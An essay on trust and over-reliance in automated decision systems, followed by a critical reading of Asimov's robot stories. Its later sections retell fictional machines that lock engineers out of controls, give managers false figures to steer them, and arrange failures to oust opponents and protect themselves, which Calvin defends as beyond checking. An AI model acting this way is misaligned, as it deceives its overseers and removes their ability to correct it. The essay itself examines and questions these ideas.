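# Human Trust in Automated Decisions: From Fear of Robots to Deference to Machine Judgement

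## What it means to trust, rely on and defer to a machine

An automated decision system is a machine, formula or program that makes a decision or recommends one to a person. Examples include autopilots, credit scores and chatbots that answer medical questions. Since the 1950s, psychologists and engineers have studied when people prefer such a system's judgement to a person's, how they respond when the system errs, and why they sometimes stop checking it. Isaac Asimov's science fiction moves from the "Frankenstein complex", his name for the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers, to government by machines that nobody can check. It is hard to discuss whether a similar shift has happened outside fiction, and whether the trust is deserved, without distinguishing between some words that people often use interchangeably.

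Suppose a clerk in a British benefits office must decide whether to pay an advance to someone who has just applied for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and needs to cover bills until the first payment. A program has estimated a high probability that the request is fraudulent. The clerk may fear the program because it could put clerks out of work or leave honest people without money. Trust means expecting the program to serve the clerk's purpose when the clerk cannot be sure that it will. Reliance means acting on the score, whatever the clerk's attitude to the program. Deference goes further, because the score replaces the clerk's own reading of the file. A clerk who sees a high score and looks harder at the bank statements relies on the program without deferring to it.

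The program is real, but its clerks know less than the one in that sketch. According to the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions, staff who review the high-risk requests never see a risk rating and are not told that a model picked the case. The department also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against human bias. The clerks cannot defer to a score they do not know about, but the department still relies on it to decide whose request gets a second look.

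### Following a system one does not trust

Trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which supplied the field's standard definition of trust, links the two through a model from social psychology. In this model, beliefs about a system shape an attitude to it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the act. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

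People can also defer to a machine without trusting it, as a Polish case shows. From 2014 a program in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles on the basis of 24 data points, and the profile determined what help a person could apply for. Clerks could override the program's choice, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Yet in an official evaluation 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each decision, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The evaluation figures count job centres while the override rate counts individual decisions, and some clerks must have agreed with the program. Even so, the low override rate is poor evidence of trust when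 so many job centres were critical of the tool.

Surveys show the same gap between use and trust on a larger scale. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), based on an international survey, found that 66% of people used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. The gap is starker among software developers. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), based on more than 49,000 responses, reported rising use and falling trust. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it.

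The developers can rationally use a tool they distrust, because they can check every line. People also rely on systems to save time, lighten their workload, avoid risk or find out what the system can do (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025), and they can do so without believing the output is right. The more worrying figure in the KPMG survey is that 66% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy.

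Attitudes do matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated their trust in an AI assistant after each interaction, and compares those ratings with what they did next. Higher trust went with more acceptance of wrong advice (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78), and lower trust with more rejection of right advice (−0.74 to −0.90). The researchers grouped interactions by trust level and correlated the averages, which removes much of the variation in individual behaviour. Trust shifts the odds of reliance, but it is a much weaker guide to what a particular clerk will do with a particular file.

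### When following is a mistake

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it. For a program that flags a request as fraudulent, that gives four outcomes:

| | The clerk follows the flag | The clerk rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **The flag is right** | Correct reliance: a fraudster gets nothing | Under-reliance: a fraudster gets the money |
| **The flag is wrong** | Over-reliance: an honest claimant goes without | Correct rejection: an honest claimant gets the money |

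Over-reliance is following a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right. Both terms describe what happened, whatever the cause. One possible cause of over-reliance is automation bias, which means using an automated cue instead of looking at the other evidence. Another is fear of a supervisor. As industry examples of the two failures, Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

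One weakness of the table is that it records only the person's final decision. It can't distinguish a clerk who refused a request because of the flag from one who would have refused it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, 20 of which dealt with this problem by asking people to decide once unaided and again after seeing the advice. The informative cases are those in which the person and the machine disagree at the start. They show whether people switch when only the machine is right and hold firm when only they are right. Someone can do well on one of these and badly on the other, which a single figure for agreement with the machine would conceal.

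Outside the laboratory, a worse problem is knowing whether the advice was right. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the benefits program, a flag counts as correct when a human decision maker then refuses the advance. If clerks could see the flags and deferred to them, their over-reliance would make the model look more accurate, because every wrongful refusal would count as a success. That is a strong reason to hide the score. DWP also sends clerks a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, partly to catch the fraud it misses. Using the clerks' decisions, it found the model 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample with equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests. The figure is only as reliable as the clerks' judgement, but that judgement did not come from the model.

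### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's accuracy on the task at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They add that trust should also have resolution, meaning that it changes a lot when the system's capability does, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and situations rather than to the system as a whole.

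The fairness assessment shows why specificity matters. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but clerks confirmed fraud in the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often. A flag on a 60-year-old's request was therefore weaker evidence than a flag on a 40-year-old's. A clerk who knew the model's average record, and trusted every flag to match it, would have been calibrated overall and wrong about both groups. (The ministry said it would retrain the model.)

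People can over-rely on a system even when their trust in it is calibrated. Suppose a system is right nine times in ten, a clerk working alone is right seven times in ten, and nothing in the file shows which of the system's answers are wrong. The clerk does best to accept every answer. All the remaining errors will be cases of over-reliance, but rejecting some answers to avoid them would produce more errors in total. Raees and Papangelis argue that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system may perform well but are merely complying, and that their reliance is not appropriate because they have not told good advice from bad. The disagreement depends on whether they could have done so. If the file contains clues to the system's errors, accepting every answer ignores useful information, but without such clues the clerk could only guess which answers to reject.

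### How far people move towards advice

Many decisions are not a matter of yes or no, and for numerical estimates researchers have a finer measure. A person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and then gives a final answer. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person has moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

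Suppose a person looks at a photograph of a stranger and guesses that the stranger weighs 150 pounds, receives advice that the answer is 170, and settles on 160. The person has moved 10 of a possible 20 pounds toward the advice, and so gave the advice a weight of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The advice would have had a weight of 0 if the person had stayed at 150, and 1 if the person had deferred to it by moving all the way to 170.

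When a single adviser is as good as oneself, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, because two people who judge independently make different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. If the stranger weighs 162 pounds, the first estimate is 12 too low, the advice is 8 too high, and the average is 2 too low. When both err in the same direction, the average falls between the two estimates, so it is never worse than the worse one. If the estimates are unbiased, with uncorrelated errors and the same expected squared error *s*², an answer that gives the advice a weight of *w* has an expected squared error of (1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*s*². This is smallest at *w* = 0.5, where it is half the expected squared error of either estimate alone.

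People usually move only part of the way from their own estimate towards the advice they receive. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the usual movement towards another person's advice at 30 to 35%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found a somewhat higher average of 39%, with signs that publication bias had inflated it. People moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

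This reluctance adds only modest error when the person and the adviser are equally accurate. By the formula above, a weight of 0.3 gives an expected squared error of 0.58*s*², against the best possible 0.50*s*². The added error grows when the adviser is much better, which is the usual reason for building a machine. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, the best weight is 0.8, and a person who stays at 0.3 ends up with more than two and a half times the smallest achievable squared error. As the gap widens, the best weight approaches 1. Deferring to a far more accurate system is then good estimation, provided that the person has a sound way of knowing about the gap.

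However, a low weight need not mean low trust. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reviews two other explanations, that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's and that they tend to stay anchored to the first number they thought of. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that confidence in one's first answer also reduces the weight, so a person can think well of an adviser and barely change their answer. Averages can also mislead, because a person who ignores advice seven times in ten and adopts it completely the other three has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever choosing an answer between their own and the adviser's.

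### Three time scales

The claim that people come to trust machines as they get used to them can refer to one person's use of one system, a society's attitudes over decades, or the replacement of older machines by better ones. Evidence about one of these is often a poor guide to the others.

A person's trust in a system can change within minutes. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, with recommendations from a program and feedback after each trial, in a session of about 25 minutes. While the recommendations were accurate, people gave them an average weight of 0.57. The weight fell to 0.32 when the experimenters made the recommendations worse, and recovered only to 0.46 when accuracy returned.

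Trust in AI does not necessarily grow across a society as more people use it. *An untameable beast*, from Bailiwick Express, reports that the international survey KPMG took part in found people less trusting of AI and more worried about it than in an earlier round, although many more of them were using it.

Machines also change over time. Logg and colleagues observe that most people are comfortable with weather forecasts from computer models, and attribute this to decades of widespread use. But the forecasts also became far more accurate over those decades. If people trust a good machine more than their grandparents trusted a bad one, they may be applying the same standard to better evidence.

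A comparison made at one moment cannot distinguish between these. Lee and See cite a finding that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Familiarity may be the reason, but pilots may also have had better equipment in mind, or people who are uneasy with automation may tend not to become pilots. Experiments on algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they are told it comes from an algorithm, have the same limit. They measure a preference on the day of the test and cannot show whether it was weaker a generation earlier. To show that trust has grown, researchers have to follow the same people over time or ask comparable samples the same question years apart, and in either case they have to know how accurate the machines were each time. Such work is scarce even over the shortest periods. Most of the experiments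 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed score each interaction separately and do not track how reliance develops.

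## Fear of robots in Asimov's early stories

Fiction can set out reasons to trust or fear robots, but it cannot supply the missing evidence about how trust develops, because the author decides both how the machines behave and how people feel about them. Isaac Asimov began his robot stories in 1939, at nineteen, when intelligent robots existed only in books and films. His characters argue over questions that researchers would later put to people using real machines. In *I, Robot* (1950), he revised nine of the stories and joined them into a history of robots, told by Susan Calvin, a psychologist who specializes in robots and is retiring after fifty years with their manufacturer.

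### What Asimov was writing against

Most artificial beings in earlier fiction harmed their makers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist brings a body to life and abandons it in disgust, and it kills his best friend and his bride in revenge. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers overthrow humanity. *The Artificial Alien* (Klass, 1983) points out that Čapek's robots are flesh and blood, and that the central worry in the play is that they can do any job a person can. Metal robots soon followed. *What Isaac Asimov Reveals About Living with A.I* (RealClearBooks, 2025) cites Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which machines smash buildings to rubble.

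Asimov was tired of this plot. In a passage quoted in Waldrop's *A Question of Responsibility* (1987), he described his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Eando Binder had already published "I, Robot", the first of a series about a sympathetic robot named Adam Link, in January 1939. *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), by the roboticist Robin Murphy on Robohub, recounts how police kill Adam's dog and put Adam in jail, where he finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and realises why everyone treats him so badly. Asimov read Binder's story and started "Robbie" that June.

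Asimov later named the fear behind the old plot the Frankenstein complex. A guide to technophobia from Aberystwyth University quotes his definition of it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", which he extended to computers. By that definition, people who have good reason to fear robots do not have the complex. Asimov thought good reasons were rare, because robots are artefacts and people build safety into what they make. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have valves. This is a fair reply to the charge that making a robot is sacrilege, but it does not show that a particular robot is safe, since some pressure cookers have faulty valves.

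Asimov wrote in 1981 that his stories had "self-consciously combated" the complex. His aims at the time may have been more modest. In *The Complete Robot*, he remembers wanting to sell stories to magazines, earn some money towards his college tuition and see his name in print.

The robots' equivalent of the hilt is a set of rules that their makers build into every robot's brain. Asimov first spelled out these Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942):

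1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The Laws are ranked, but each sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and a strong enough potential from a lower Law can balance a weak one from a higher Law. In "Runaround" two engineers on Mercury, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, casually tell a robot to fetch the selenium they need to survive. The robot is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law, and the danger near the selenium pool cancels out the casual order. Although no part of it has failed, the robot runs in circles around the pool, quoting Gilbert and Sullivan. The two men nearly die before Powell brings the First Law into play by exposing himself to the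 deadly sunlight.

### The parents' argument in "Robbie"

In "Robbie", George and Grace Weston own a mute robot that looks after their eight-year-old daughter, Gloria. Grace wants to get rid of it because, she says, no one knows what it may be thinking, and some small part could come loose and send it berserk. Most of the villagers consider it dangerous and keep their children away from the house in the evenings, and Grace has to meet them every day when she shops. She also complains that Gloria will not play with other children. This last objection applies even to a robot that works perfectly, which could isolate a child more than a faulty one because she would have less reason to leave it.

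Grace was happy with the machine at first, when it was a novelty, saved her work and was fashionable to own. She began to worry after two years of apparently faultless service, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the change.

George replies that a robot is far more trustworthy than a human nursemaid. The makers built Robbie only to be a child's companion, so it "can't help being faithful and loving and kind". An engineer from the company overhauls it twice a year. George says it is mathematically impossible for Robbie to do harm, because the robot would stop working long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law. He thinks he or his wife is more likely to go mad than Robbie is to go wrong.

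George is right to compare the robot with human nurses, who can be careless or cruel. But he knows little about how safe the robot is. If robots like Robbie had a one-in-ten chance of going berserk each year, 81% of them would still get through two years without incident. Otherwise, he relies on the company that sold him the robot and employs the inspector. George himself is somewhat uneasy, and gives "an involuntary nervous shiver" as he dismisses his wife's fear.

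George eventually gives in, and the robot goes back to the company. Gloria pines for Robbie and loses five pounds in a month. Her parents take her to New York to help her forget, and then to the robot factory to show her that robots are only machines. Robbie is working there. Gloria runs towards him across the path of a tractor, and Robbie snatches her away when the human overseers are too slow to stop the vehicle. Grace realises that her husband arranged the reunion, but she agrees that Robbie can stay "until he rusts".

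The rescue resolves few of the objections Gloria's mother raised. It shows that Robbie is fast and will protect Gloria, which is evidence against the fear that it will hurt her. However, Gloria was in danger only because of George's scheme to bring the robot back. The robot's thoughts are still hidden, the neighbours have seen nothing to change their minds, and Gloria is more attached to it than ever.

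The wider public does not come to accept robots either. Calvin recalls that opposition began as robots became more human. Labour unions opposed competition for their members' jobs, and religious critics called the makers blasphemers and demon-creators. Walking, talking robots arrived in 2002, and between 2003 and 2007 most governments banned robots on Earth except for scientific research, so Gloria had to give up Robbie after all. The makers had tried to prevent the bans by making robots conspicuously servile. In "Runaround", Powell and Donovan find some old models that call them "Master" and will not normally move without a rider, but Donovan observes that the servility didn't help. The company survived by selling robots for use in space.

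Calvin calls all this opposition ridiculous, but the unions' objection is different from the Frankenstein complex. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to robots fear that the robots will work well, and the Three Laws do not protect wages.

### A robot that works for the wrong reasons

George trusts a robot because he thinks he knows what its makers built into it, but in "Reason" (1941), Powell comes to trust one whose beliefs he knows are false. He and Donovan have assembled a robot, Cutie, to run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. Cutie finds it absurd that creatures as feeble as the two men could have made it. It decides that the station's energy converter is its creator, converts the other robots to this religion, and shuts the men out of the control room. Then an electron storm threatens to push the beam off target. If the beam strays by a hundredth of a "millisecond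 of arc", it will devastate hundreds of square miles of Earth. Cutie, who denies that Earth exists, holds the beam to within a ten-thousandth, believing that it is only keeping the dials where its Master wants them.

Donovan asks Powell how they can trust the station to Cutie, a robot that doesn't believe in Earth. Powell asks whether Cutie can do the job, and Donovan admits that it can. "Then what's the difference what he believes!" says Powell. Powell has a point, because the men also steered by the dials, and did it less well than Cutie. He suggests sending new robots to Cutie to learn the religion before they take over other stations.

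But Powell has seen Cutie handle only one kind of trouble, a severe storm during which the dials were accurate. While they are accurate, keeping them steady protects Earth, so Cutie's false belief does no harm. If a dial failed, a human operator could believe a warning from Earth, but Cutie has already explained away the telescope and every book in the library, and would presumably explain away the warning too.

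Powell also suggests that Cutie was unknowingly obeying the First Law when it kept the men away from the controls, because it could control the beam better than they could. He thinks of this only after the storm, and the theory would be more convincing if he had used it to predict the result. Before the storm, he saw the lockout as a catastrophe. He then goes home without mentioning Cutie's religion to his replacement, who has just said that the robot had better be good if it is going to touch the controls.

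### A better official

In "Evidence" (1946), Francis Quinn, a political fixer, claims that Stephen Byerley, a lawyer running for mayor, is a robot, because nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep. Calvin explains that breaking one of the Three Laws would prove Byerley human, but keeping them all would not prove him a robot, since he may "simply be a very good man".

Byerley refuses an X-ray, citing his right to privacy. At a rally, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him to prove his humanity, and Byerley knocks the man down. Calvin pronounces Byerley human, and he wins the election. Afterwards she tells him that a robot may strike a human being only when the "human" is another robot.

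Calvin would rather have had a robot in office. She tells Byerley that it would be incapable of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice, and that it would leave after a decent term because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. Byerley objects that a robot's brain is less complex than a human one. Calvin answers that it would have advisers, as human rulers do.

Calvin's case depends entirely on the Laws. She can predict that a robot with the Laws will behave well, but by her own reasoning she cannot tell from good behaviour whether a candidate has them. The voters never agree to trust a robot. They elect Byerley because he throws a punch, after arranging to be provoked, and this convinces them that he isn't one. They fear robots as much on election day as they did before the campaign, and Calvin, whose expert word they accepted, doesn't tell them her suspicions.

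### The expert's fear

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) removes the assumption behind Calvin's confidence. At a military research base in space, scientists sometimes spend short periods in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them. The First Law makes ordinary robots rush in to protect them from even this small risk, and the radiation can destroy the robots' brains. The government secretly orders a few robots with a weaker First Law, which forbids them to harm people but does not require them to prevent harm. When an irritable physicist swears at one of these robots and tells it to lose itself, it hides among sixty-two ordinary robots that look identical to it.

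Calvin wants all sixty-three destroyed. She argues that robots are superior to people and that only the First Law stops them from resenting human orders. Her colleague Peter Bogert says she is showing a Frankenstein complex, although he grants that it has "a certain justification". The altered robots have worked for nine months without hurting anyone. Calvin replies that a robot with the weaker Law could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, then change its mind and let the weight kill him.

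The robot is hard to find because it knows she is looking for it. She interviews all sixty-three robots and cannot tell them apart. She then drops a weight towards a man, with a hidden force beam ready to knock it aside, and the altered robot jumps up with the others to save him, although it is free to stay seated. She repeats the test with electric cables blocking their path, which the robots believe will kill them. The ordinary robots should still try to save the man, but none of them moves, because the altered robot has persuaded them that a dead robot cannot rescue anybody.

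For the last test, Calvin sits under the weight herself. She has the robots warned of deadly gamma rays between them and her, but the rays are actually harmless infrared. Only the altered robot has learned at the base to tell the two apart, and it starts forward before it remembers that the others can't. When she identifies it, it tries to attack her, and the physicist destroys it with real gamma rays.

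Grace Weston complains that no one knows what a robot may be thinking, and this proves true even of the leading expert. The story also undermines George's trust in the manufacturer's assurances. The general in charge says the government's only defence against opponents of robots has been that the First Law is unbreakable. The government and the company have now weakened that Law and are hiding the change. People on Earth who distrust robots may be wrong about most robots, but they are right to doubt what officials tell them.

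### What the 1950 book changed

The book arranges the stories by the dates of their fictional events, which is not the order in which they appeared in magazines.

| Story | Magazine publication | Place in the book | Date of main events in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robbie" | 1940 | First | 1998 |
| "Reason" | 1941 | Third | Half a year after "Runaround" |
| "Runaround" | 1942 | Second | 2015 |
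| "Evidence" | 1946 | Eighth | 2032 |
| "Little Lost Robot" | 1947 | Sixth | 2029 |

Magazine readers met Calvin's ideal robot ruler half a year before the robot that attacks her. The book reverses the order, which looks like progress but also makes Calvin harder to believe. In "Evidence" she says that nobody can construct a robot's brain without the Three Laws, three years after a robot with an altered version of one of them nearly killed her.

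Asimov also rewrote "Robbie". The magazine version, published as "Strange Playfellow", does not mention the First Law. In it, George argues that a robot built to be a child's companion cannot help being a good one. The 1950 version gave him a stronger argument, the First Law's mathematical guarantee. It also made the public more hostile to robots by adding bad feeling in the village and a reference to the unions.

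"Reason" probably changed in a similar way. Powell's explanation in terms of the First Law probably did not appear in that form in the 1941 magazine version, because the Laws were not stated explicitly until 1942. Without that explanation, the engineers can see that the robot performs superbly but have no theory of why it should continue to do so.

Calvin's recollections tie the stories together. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *I, Robot*, Asimov wrote her into stories that had not originally included her. In the book's version of "Robbie", she is a teenager taking notes in a museum. She also tells the reader about the bans and calls them stupid. Her recollections lead up to "The Evitable Conflict", the 1950 story in which machines run the world's economy.

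The steady movement from fear to trust in *I, Robot* comes largely from the new order of the stories and from Calvin's commentary, although "Robbie" already took the robot's side when it was first published. Within the stories, the public barely changes. Robots are still illegal on Earth in "Reason" and "Evidence", and a hostile crowd turns out against Byerley. The characters who come to trust a robot, such as Grace and Powell, have mostly watched one do something impressive. Even Calvin's interviewer, a thirty-two-year-old journalist who cannot remember a world without robots, stares at her "with a sort of horror" on hearing that Byerley may have been one.

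### Do the stories justify the fear?

Some critics think Asimov undermined his own case. In a 1980 passage quoted in the Encyclopedia.com entry, Gorman Beauchamp wrote that the stories provide "additional fictional evidence to justify" the Frankenstein complex, and that Asimov's machines differ little from Shelley's monster. Robert Geraci, writing in 2007, saw more ambivalence. In his reading, the human characters waver because they want the safety that robots offer but also fear the machines.

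Beauchamp is right that the robots are dangerous. Asimov himself wrote that they might be, "but surely safety factors would be built in". The danger in these stories usually has a cause that an engineer can find, such as a careless order or a weakened Law, and nobody suffers for having created a mind. If the Frankenstein complex is the belief that artificial beings will by nature turn on their makers, most of the stories count against it. They give much more support to the fear that people will weaken an inconvenient safeguard and then hide what they have done.

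Calvin's theory in "Little Lost Robot" is an exception, since she thinks that robots would naturally resent human masters if the First Law did not restrain them. Yet the story also resembles Shelley's novel, which is less hostile to invention than the films based on it. Googe (2017), in *I Ought to be Thy Adam*, argues that readers can fault Frankenstein for rejecting the creature rather than for making it. Asimov's robot, too, becomes dangerous after a man insults it and sends it away.

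A more practical objection is that nobody in the stories explains how to build the Laws. Klass sees them as a symbol of Asimov's confidence that people would stay in control, and quotes a character in Robert Heinlein's novel *Friday* (1982) who enjoyed such stories as a student. "But in practice, how could you do it?" the character asks, wondering what could make an intelligent machine loyal to human beings. George Weston is right to trust Robbie because Asimov has decided that the First Law works, but the owner of a real machine would need evidence that its safeguards work.

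## Trust in governing machines in Asimov's stories from 1950 on

Nobody can supply such evidence in "The Evitable Conflict", which Asimov published in June 1950 and placed last in *I, Robot*. By 2052, four giant computers called the Machines, one in each region, run the world's economy. They count as robots, so the First Law forbids them to harm people. Stephen Byerley, the politician who may himself be a robot, is now World Co-ordinator. He credits the Machines with ending unemployment, famine and war, and says people follow them because they know it is wise to do so.

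Then World Steel makes 20,000 long tons too much, the Mexican Canal falls two months behind, the mercury mines at Almadén produce too little, and a food plant at Tientsin lays off workers. These problems are minor in themselves. The extra steel, for example, would meet only a few days' demand. But the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes, and Byerley fears that war will return if they fail.

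He asks Vincent Silver, the manufacturer's director of research, to check the Machines. Silver replies that no human can. Mathematicians spent years calculating one artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and reached the Machines after ten such steps. Silver is still certain that the Machines contain no errors, because they correct themselves, but he cannot have checked the self-correction either. If each step had a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that the later steps preserved, the finished Machine would have almost a one in ten chance of containing at least one flaw.

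Byerley also asks a Machine, giving it the original data about steel, its own answer and what happened next. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation," which a broken Machine might also have said. Silver suggests that the Machine may have too little data, which he thinks unlikely, or that the First Law stops it from admitting that it could have harmed anyone.

### Four officials and one habit

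Byerley then visits the officials who run the four regions.

| Region and official | View of the Machine | Explanation of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern: Ching Hso-lin | It does all the work, and his own job is a sinecure | At Tientsin, the growing complexity of the industry |
| Tropic: Lincoln Ngoma | A convenience that the region could do without | On the canal, an engineer's miscalculation |
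| European: Madame Szegeczowska | It can only advise Europe to depend on the North | At Almadén, Northern owners who may not have consulted it |
| Northern: Hiram Mackenzie | A tool that cannot replace human judgement | In general, a shortage of people who ask good questions |

The officials behave almost identically despite their widely different attitudes. Ngoma is among the most dismissive of the Machine, yet he describes his region's routine this way: "We feed it data. We take its results. We do what it says." He believes the Tropics would manage without it, only more slowly, but they have not tried.

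Ching defers to the Machine most openly, and his region's figures support him. Waste is below a tenth of 1% of turnover, although the region grows more than two thousand strains of yeast, each with its own diet, for customers whose tastes keep changing. Byerley points out that waste was closer to a thousandth of 1% in the Machine's first years. Ching answers that the yeast industry has since grown twentyfold, and that bigger systems have more imperfections. His explanation is reasonable, but he has no way to distinguish it from a slow failure of the Machine, which would produce the same trend.

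Szegeczowska is resigned to whatever the Machine advises. She says that Europe is old and tired, and that peace is pleasant after seven thousand years of war. She doubts that the Machine caused the trouble at Almadén, but her only evidence against the mines' owners is that they are Northerners, whose word she would never take.

Mackenzie, who thinks officials should know their robotics, gives the most careful defence. He argues first that nobody can feed a Machine false data, because it rejects whatever conflicts with the rest of its data. If someone entered an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, it would not give an answer. Getting false data past it would take a self-consistent set, which he thinks is almost impossible to produce. The weakness of his test is that it also rejects data that is true but improbable, such as the correct figure for a July unlike any on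 record.

Mackenzie also says that the Machine has limits. Expert cotton buyers pull a tuft from a bale, feel it, listen to it crackle, touch it with their tongues and assign it to one of about a dozen classes. They cannot explain how they do it, so nobody knows what data the Machine would need to do the same. Mackenzie's trust is specific in the way Lee and See recommend, since he can name a task at which the Machine would fail. But knowing that it can't grade cotton does not help him judge whether its decisions about steel are right.

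### How to steer a disobedient executive

Byerley decides people must be ignoring the Machines' instructions. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who resent being "the Machine's office-boy". Its members include five directors of World Steel, the engineer in charge of the canal, at least one man involved in the mercury mines, and Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant in the East has gone bankrupt. Byerley thinks they are accepting losses now to destroy public faith in the Machines.

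Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, tells him that disobedience cannot work, because the Machines treat every departure from their instructions as data for the next problem. A Machine learns how far and in which direction an executive strays, then biases its next answer so that the same deviation leads to the right result.

Asimov gives no figures, but the weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves, shows how this would work. Suppose the best output for a factory is 100 units and its manager, left alone, would choose 80. If the manager gives advice a weight of 0.5, honest advice of 100 produces an output of only 90. The Machine must advise 120, because half the distance from 80 to 120 is 20. If the weight is only 0.1, the Machine must advise 280. In general:

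advice = first estimate + (best answer − first estimate) ÷ weight on advice

The method fails when the weight is zero, because the manager ignores the advice. It is also fragile when the weight is small. Suppose the Machine bases its advice of 280 on a weight of 0.1, but the manager gives it a weight of 0.2. Output rises to 120, which is as far from the best level of 100 as the manager's own choice of 80. If the weight were 0.6 instead of an expected 0.5, output would be 104. If an obedient successor follows the original advice of 280, output will be 280.

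Averages can also mislead the Machine. If a mean weight of 0.3 comes from a manager who adopts three answers in ten and ignores the rest, the formula prescribes advice of about 147, and the factory produces either 80 or 147. Output averages the desired 100 but misses it by at least 20 every month.

The formula also assumes that a manager gives all advice the same weight. A manager who would move a tenth of the way towards 130 may well dismiss 280, particularly if the factory cannot make that much. The Machine would then have to raise its figure again, making the advice even less believable. Managers who discovered the practice could work back from the inflated figure to the original, or start ignoring all figures, and the Machine would have to predict which. Real systems can adjust their advice for users who habitually discount it, but they face the same difficulties.

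Even when the correction works, it depends on giving the manager a false number, because the Machine can safely give true numbers only to people who already trust it completely.

### Calvin's unfalsifiable Machines

If the Machines can correct for disobedience, there should be no surplus steel. Calvin concludes that the Machines are working correctly and making the errors on purpose. She argues that because they work for everybody, they have extended the First Law to forbid harm to humanity as a whole. Economic disorder would harm humanity most, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. So they protect themselves by arranging small failures that remove their enemies from positions of power.

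Calvin's theory explains some details better than Byerley's. Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer, insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. Ching was surprised that the Machine had not warned Vrasayana to modernize his plant. Calvin also predicts that Byerley will run into trouble at every turn if he tries to suppress the Society. Byerley could test that prediction and look for a record of the first answer Villafranca received.

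But the pattern they are both trying to explain is weak. Byerley looked for Society members among the failures, but he did not count the members who prospered or the failures that involved no members. A club of leading industrialists will have members in many large firms anyway. Nobody connects a member with the layoffs at Tientsin, which helped to start the inquiry. Early in the conversation, Calvin also mentions a more ordinary possibility, which she never returns to. Each Machine assumes that the other three are right, so a fault in one would spread to all of them.

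Calvin's larger claim, that the Machines know what is best and are doing it, cannot be tested. If the economy runs well, she can say the Machines are right, and if it runs badly, that they have a hidden reason. If they refuse to explain, she can say the explanation would have made people unhappy. She even allows that the ideal future might be a pastoral society, a rigid caste system or anarchy, so ruin would not count against them either. An observation supports a theory only if it would have been less likely had the theory been false, and Calvin's theory fits every observation equally well. If the Machines obstructed Byerley's ban, that would show they were powerful and intended to survive, but not whether they were good.

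When Byerley asks how anyone can take a chance on Calvin being right, she says, "You must," and cites the Machine's refusal to explain itself as evidence. Earlier, when he objected that she was guessing, she told him to rely on a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. But at the start of the evening she had said that the Machines have so little personality that her only method of analysing robots is virtually useless on them.

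### Horrible or wonderful

When Byerley understands that humanity has lost control of its future, he says "How horrible!" Calvin replies "Perhaps how wonderful!", and the fire goes out. According to a 2026 Deseret News article on the story, Asimov leaves the decision to his readers with this ending.

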